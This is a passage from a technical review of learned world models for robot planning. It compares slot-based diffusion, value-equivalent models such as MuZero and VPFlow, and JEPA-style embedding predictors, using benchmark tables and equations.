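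In the control comparison, Plepi and Behnke trained a separate inverse dynamics model for each kind of latent, but they report results with true futures only for slots. The VAE latents' low scores might therefore partly reflect inverse dynamics models that can't infer actions from them.

On CLIPort, a simulated task of putting blocks in bowls, SlotDiT also did best among the learned predictors with available scores, with 73.0% success against 10.0% for the best VAE latents. Perfect predictions would have given 87.0%, so errors in the predicted slots did lower success here.

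The gap widened much further on LanguageTable when the test differed from the training data:

| Test | SlotDiT | Slots from the true future |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, familiar type of instruction | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 blocks, "to the left of the red block" | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 4 blocks, "to the left of the board" | 59.0% | 84.0% |
| 8 blocks, familiar type of instruction | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| 8 blocks, "to the left of the red block" | 17.0% | 53.0% |
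| 8 blocks, "to the left of the board" | 34.0% | 69.0% |

With eight blocks and a familiar type of instruction, the success rate fell 20 points even with perfect predictions, and 50 points with SlotDiT's, so the density over slot trajectories transferred worse than the slots themselves. The slots also transferred imperfectly, presumably because the model has only eight of them to represent eight blocks, a robot arm and a table. Plepi and Behnke acknowledge that a model with a fixed number of slots can merge objects in cluttered scenes. With eight blocks and the board instruction, the VideoVAE model succeeded 27.0% of the time, not far below SlotDiT's 34.0%.

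SlotDiT's lead was also smaller on real videos. On LanguageTable-Real, the judge accepted 64.6% of its videos and 61.1% of VideoVAE's. On BridgeData V2, which shows a robot handling household objects, TextOCVP scored 63.4% and SlotDiT 57.6%. A second judge ranked SlotDiT higher, at 66.1% to TextOCVP's 62.4%. The judges differed by 8.5 points on the same SlotDiT videos, more than the difference between the models, so we can't tell from these scores whether diffusion helped. Both judges scored SlotDiT above the VAE latents they evaluated. There were no control tests on real robots.

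Slots also make diffusion faster. SlotDiT processes ten vectors per frame on CLIPort instead of 256, and it generated 39 frames in 4.2 seconds, compared with 23.8 seconds for the model using Stable Diffusion's VAE.

### New combinations of familiar properties

Researchers often expect object latents to help models generalise to new combinations of attributes. For example, a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres should handle a blue cube if it represents each object separately. SlotDiT's eight-block scenes contain new combinations of colour and shape, but they also contain more objects and clutter, so they can't isolate the effect of the new combinations.

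*Imagine the Unseen World* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Systematic Visual Imagination Benchmark to test this question. Each image contains two objects, and the model has to generate the next image according to a fixed rule, such as swapping the objects' shapes. The test images contain only combinations of properties that never appeared in training. Difficulty depends on the share of the remaining combinations included in training, which ranges from 60% (easy) to 20% (hard). The table shows LPIPS averaged over four rules, where lower is better.

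| Model | Flat shapes, easy | Flat shapes, hard | 3D objects, easy | 3D objects, hard | Textured 3D, easy | Textured 3D, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.295 |
| VAE with latent dynamics | 0.128 | 0.241 | 0.076 | 0.188 | 0.382 | 0.375 |
| Slots with latent dynamics | 0.053 | 0.183 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
| True object properties | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.141 | 0.140 |

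When training covered few combinations of simple objects, slots had the lowest error of the learned models, but it was still about nine times that of a model given the true properties of the 3D objects. Slots lost this advantage on textured objects, which Kim and colleagues attribute to slot attention failing to separate them.

In an extreme version of the test, each shape appeared in training with only one colour and one size. Every model failed, including the one given the true properties. A better representation of objects would not have helped, because the training data did not show whether the rule depended on shape, colour or size.

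Better slots seem to help planning. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, compared slots from different stages of an encoder's training, keeping the dynamics model and planner the same. In PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, success rose with the foreground ARI of the slots (correlation 0.96), then levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. On a 3D cube task, success levelled off early. Slots from later in training may also be better in ways that ARI doesn't measure.

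Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the appearance of the objects. Their slot model kept the highest success rate. The success rate of DINO-WM, which predicts similar pretrained image features without grouping them into slots, fell only moderately, while that of LeWM, which learns a single vector for the whole image from scratch, collapsed. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained features. When an object's shape changed, all the models failed, because a new shape responds differently when pushed.

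In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026, ICML) compared pretrained features with and without slots. They trained transformers to answer questions about rendered scenes and tested them on objects with unseen combinations of properties. The transformers without slots received 256 DINOv2 feature vectors per image, and those with slots received seven slots computed from the same features.

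Across nine settings, slots changed accuracy by −0.3 to +12.3 points with a two-layer transformer and by −3.5 to +3.0 points with a five-layer transformer. In the hardest setting with textured objects, slots raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.6% with the small transformer and from 55.4% to 55.5% with the larger one. Slots also helped more with fewer training images. Even a transformer that received the true properties of every object answered fewer than 80% of the questions correctly in the hardest setting, although it was almost perfect on familiar combinations.

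This study tests question answering, not control, but its results suggest that part of SlotDiT's lead could depend on scale. Plepi and Behnke used transformers of similar, modest size for most of their latents, and widening the transformer for Stable Diffusion's VAE raised judged success from 49.2% to 54.3%. That is still far below SlotDiT's 79.7%, but they did not test much larger models.

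## Whether a planner needs a generative model

SlotDiT plans by sampling future slots, and on familiar tasks it nearly matched a system that was given the true future. Other agents plan well without any distribution over future scenes. Their success challenges a premise of the argument for generative models, that a model must produce the states its encoder would have inferred if the imagined future had happened.

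### Models that predict only reward and value

A planner uses a model to compare courses of action, so it may need only the quantities that enter the comparison. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. In their definition, a model consists of a reward function $r$ and a transition distribution $p$. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, the model's Bellman operator computes

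$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if their operators agree for every policy and function in those sets.

If a door opens onto a red or a blue room with equal probability, and colour never affects the reward, a model that always predicts a red room is value equivalent to the true model for all functions that ignore colour. A planner loses nothing by using it, even though it never generates a blue room. The two models are no longer equivalent if the set of functions includes one that gives blue rooms a value of 1 and red rooms 0. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true model's update is then 0.495 and the other model's is 0.

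Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the class of value-equivalent models until only the true model remains. The class shrinks slowly. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. With four independent policies and ten independent value functions, their bound on the dimension of the class is still 36,000, and it reaches zero only with 100 functions. They also prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that is not value equivalent even when the model class contains one that is. A network too small to model everything may therefore do better if its training objective reflects what the planner will use.

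MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks:

1. A representation network turns past observations into a hidden state.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction network estimates the value of each hidden state and the probability of each next action.

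A tree search uses the model's predicted rewards, values and action probabilities to choose an action. In training, the model predicts five steps ahead, following the actions the agent actually took. The loss compares the predicted rewards with the observed ones, and the values and action probabilities with targets from the search and the game's outcome. The loss does not require the hidden state to reconstruct the observation or match the encoding of a later one.

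MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect model, even when the searches were about a hundred times longer than those in training.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder either, but it keeps part of the usual objective. Hu and Xu (2026) explain in *VPFlow* that TD-MPC2 trains its latents to predict future states and learns values from one-step targets, which add the reward received to the estimated value of the next state. Its planner then searches over action sequences using predicted rewards and values.

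VPFlow drops state prediction altogether. It learns from recorded trajectories to reach any state that someone names as the goal. Each step before the goal costs 1, so if a recorded trajectory reached the goal $d$ steps after a certain state, the return from that state is exactly

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value target is −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63.4 for a goal 100 steps away. VPFlow encodes a state, moves the latent forward along the recorded actions, and trains the value at each predicted latent to match this target.

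Hu and Xu tested VPFlow on 30 data sets from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data. On the 17 data sets that supply the state directly, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method. On the 13 image data sets, it succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Three planners that predict future latents, including TD-MPC2, scored zero on 12 of those 13.

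They also trained the same architecture to match the next latent instead of the value. This cut the latent prediction error by one to eight orders of magnitude but did not raise the success rate on any of four data sets. On one, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%, and on another from 79.2% to zero. The drop to zero is weak evidence against latent prediction in general, because the comparison model's encoder had collapsed to a trivially predictable output and its loss had no term to prevent that.

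In successful runs through a maze with camera input, VPFlow's imagined latents left the region that encoded states occupy. The value network is trained on predicted latents as well as encoded ones, so it may still work outside that region. Over 16 imagined steps in another task, VPFlow's latents were farther from the encodings of the real states than the state-predicting version's were, but their values were usually closer to the real states' values.

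VPFlow contains a generative model of actions rather than scenes. A flow-matching network, a close relative of a diffusion model, learns to turn Gaussian noise into short action sequences like those in the data, and the planner searches over the noise. Across all 30 data sets, the success rate was 28.0% without a search, 10.0% with a standard search over raw actions, and 52.1% with VPFlow's search. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) also improved control by searching a policy's noise instead of raw actions. Searching raw actions had let the planner exploit errors in the dynamics model. These planners can work without a density over scenes partly because a density over actions keeps the search near behaviour like that in the data.

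### Predicting embeddings instead of images

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts future states without predicting pixels. An encoder maps each observation to a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the embedding of a future observation. The encoder can leave out details that don't help prediction, such as the individual leaves on a tree behind the robot, which a pixel decoder would have to reconstruct.

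V-JEPA 2 applies the idea to video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. A version that also receives actions has picked and placed objects with a real robot arm (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*).

The prediction loss alone has a useless optimum, since an encoder that gives every image the same embedding makes prediction perfect. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use an explicit penalty instead:

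$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted embedding, $Z$ holds a batch of embeddings, and each $u_m$ is a random direction. The statistic $T$ is small when the embeddings projected onto $u_m$ look like draws from a standard Gaussian. A distribution is Gaussian if its projections onto all directions are, and Maes and colleagues check 1,024 directions.

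This penalty matches distributions without a decoder. It resembles the part of a VAE's KL term that penalizes mismatch between the overall distribution of latents and the prior, but it lacks the part that penalizes information about each image. It compares the whole batch with a Gaussian, so each embedding can still identify its image. Pressure toward the Gaussian can cause collapse in a VAE, but it prevents collapse in LeWorldModel because identical embeddings would not match a Gaussian.

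To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, then searches for actions that bring its last predicted embedding close to the goal's. It has 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts many pretrained features per image.

LeWorldModel did worst, relative to other methods, in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that too little varies there for the embeddings to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. Matching the Gaussian more closely may help in other environments. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) gave the same architecture a penalty that approximates the Gaussian better with larger batches. On block-pushing tasks with six unseen shapes, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raised success from 77.4% to 82.0%. This was a small gain over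 LeWorldModel's own penalty, which reached 79.1% with a batch of 128.

Some direct evidence suggests that a decoder makes the latents record irrelevant detail. Hegde and colleagues added moving shapes that had no effect on the task to simulated robot scenes, then used a linear model to predict the shapes' positions from the latents. In a block-pushing task, the linear model explained 79% of the variance with a reconstruction-based model's latents and none with their decoder-free model's. The decoder-free latents gave better estimates of the robot and block (81% against 64%), but worse ones on a lifting task (42% against 56%). Dropping the decoder can therefore lose useful detail too, and DreamerV3 depended mainly on its reconstruction signal.

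### Realistic videos and successful actions

Better images may not make an image-generating model more useful for planning. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators by the success of an agent that plans with them. A base policy proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of each, and a scoring policy picks one. The agent acts on that plan, observes the result and repeats the cycle.

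The table shows two of the four tasks, with a vision-language model as the base policy. In the recognition task, the agent moves around to identify an object that may be partly hidden. In the navigation task, it must reach the place shown in a photograph. "Adapted" means Zhang and colleagues trained the generator further on pairs of actions and observations.

| Video generator | Parameters | Recognition | Navigation |
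|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| Wan2.1 | 14 billion | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| SVD, adapted | 1.5 billion | 61.0% | 43.1% |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 14 billion | 62.6% | 45.1% |

Adapting the small generator helped more than switching to one nine times its size. The recognition scores come from 551 episodes, so each has a standard error of about two points, and the ranking of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The best recognition score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a proprietary, text-controlled generator that was not adapted.

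Success was more closely related to "controllability" than to visual quality. Controllability was measured by the perceptual similarity between the predicted views and the views that the actions actually led to, so it reflects prediction accuracy. The study is therefore evidence for judging a world model by how accurately it predicts next states rather than by how attractive its videos look. In robot manipulation, where contact matters, the best generator raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5% over 200 episodes, which is well within sampling error. With a weaker base policy, it raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%.

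In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) also questioned accuracy, using a software platform that runs several world models under the same conditions. On the block-pushing task Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and TD-MPC2 12%. TD-MPC2 normally collects its own data, and they suspect that with recorded data it chose unfamiliar actions whose outcomes it predicted wrongly.

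They then compared LeWorldModel's prediction error on successful and failed attempts. The four settings, with 256 trajectories each, ranged from expert demonstrations in training to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successes and failures largely overlapped. They found the same with PLDM, an earlier joint-embedding model. They report no correlation coefficient. Because each comparison is between attempts by one model, the results don't show whether a more accurate model would plan better.

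Raw prediction error may be the wrong way to judge a model used for planning. A one-centimetre error does not matter when a robot is crossing a room, but it can make a grasp fail. Wu and colleagues score a model by multiplying three quantities: how small its rollout error is relative to the task's tolerance, how distinctly different actions change its predictions, and how rarely a search finds plans that look better than an expert's. Across tasks, the score's rank correlation with planning success was at least 0.75, including on models and data sets not used to develop it. A model can do well on all three quantities without a decoder.

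### New tasks and random events

A model fitted to one task's rewards can omit what the next task needs, as the red-room model did. The closest experimental evidence comes from *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), in which He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three games and measured how well the learned models predicted the rewards that other policies would earn. The predictions were worse for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent. Planning still helped, because MuZero's policy network steered the search toward actions for which the model was more accurate. The experiment varied the policy but not the task, so it only suggests what would happen with a new task.

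VPFlow partly avoids this problem because its latent dynamics don't depend on the goal. The same predicted latent has to give the right value for every goal, so each added goal constrains it further. But VPFlow covers only tasks that can be specified as a state to reach. Reaching a state without entering a red room would need a different value function, and perhaps information that the latents have dropped.

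Random outcomes are a separate difficulty. MuZero's dynamics network and LeWorldModel's predictor are both deterministic. LeWorldModel's squared-error loss, like SOLD's, favours the average of the possible outcomes. LeWorldModel's embeddings are meant to follow a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian, in which nearly every draw has a length close to 14. The average of two unrelated draws has a length of about 9.8, so if two unrelated outcomes were equally likely, the prediction would be an embedding that practically no image has.

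This averaging also distorts planning. Suppose an action leads to the goal or to an unrelated state with equal probability. The squared distance to the goal is 0 or about 384, so it averages about 192. The averaged prediction has a squared distance of only about 96, an underestimate equal to the variance of the possible outcomes. The planner would therefore choose this gamble over an action certain to end at a squared distance of 150, even though the gamble is worse on average.

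A value-based model can avoid the problem if its value function is linear in the latent, because the value of the average is then the average of the values. *λ-models* (2023) lists needing only the expected next state as an advantage of value-aware models. But it also proves that MuZero's method of learning the model and value function together is biased in stochastic environments, even when the model class contains the true environment. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proposed corrections in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, and concluded that deterministic models can be sufficient for accurate values but that calibrated stochastic models are still better. As *λ-models* points out, almost all common benchmarks are deterministic, so the successes of deterministic planners are little evidence of how they would perform in environments where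 chance matters.

Some uses also require the generated future. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists training data, simulated practice and policy evaluation among the uses of robot world models. A model that outputs only values cannot supply camera images to another robot's policy. Hou and colleagues add that plausible videos are of limited use for control if they don't follow from the robot's actions.

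### How far ahead latent models can plan

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether latent prediction is accurate enough to choose actions for distant goals. They froze five pretrained visual encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and trained a predictor on each with data from simulated robot tasks. At points along expert demonstrations, the model predicted the results of five steps of the expert's actions and of 100 random alternatives. It then ranked the action sequences by how close their predicted results came to a later frame of the demonstration. The plannable range is the largest distance to that frame at which the expert's actions still ranked, on average, in the best 10%.

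The range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger had a lower prediction error but the same range. Training on rollouts longer than five steps didn't extend the range either.

When the real simulator replaced the learned model, every prediction was perfect, but the planner still planned only five steps ahead. Its success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead, and the learned model reached 40% at twenty steps. Most of the failure therefore came from the score, which was the distance to the target. That distance is a poor guide when a robot must first move its gripper around an object, or when good and bad plans both end far from the goal.

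Alrasheed and colleagues then tried several remedies on 16 tasks with V-JEPA 2.1:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new observations | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning after each step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, replanning, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, replanning, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning, subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

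The subgoals were images from an expert's run of the same episode. In an earlier comparison, the same kind of planner with an untrained predictor succeeded 0.8% of the time, so the subgoals alone were not enough.

These results support both positions. A value function that measures the number of steps remaining, like VPFlow's, would replace the faulty score without generating anything. This is a conjecture, since Alrasheed and colleagues did not test value-based models or TD-MPC2. However, the most effective remedy was supplying intermediate scenes. An agent without an expert would have to generate these scenes, and they would need to be possible and reachable from the current state, as with the imagined goals of RIG and its successors.

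### When each kind of model is enough

A planner needs only a model of rewards and values when the designer knows the tasks in advance and the search stays near actions in the data. Board games and most Atari games meet these conditions, and goal-conditioned values extend this approach to any goal state that the data cover. Deterministic embedding prediction needs no rewards, so it suits new goals that a person can show in a picture, if the rollout can reach the goal and the outcomes of actions are nearly certain.

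When an action can lead to several outcomes with different consequences, the safest choice is to predict a distribution over next states. This distribution can be over latents instead of images, as in PlaNet and the Dreamer agents.

With either kind of model, a planner still needs a probability density over scenes when it starts a simulated episode from scratch, opens a door onto an unfamiliar room, or must reach a distant goal through subgoals that no demonstration supplies.
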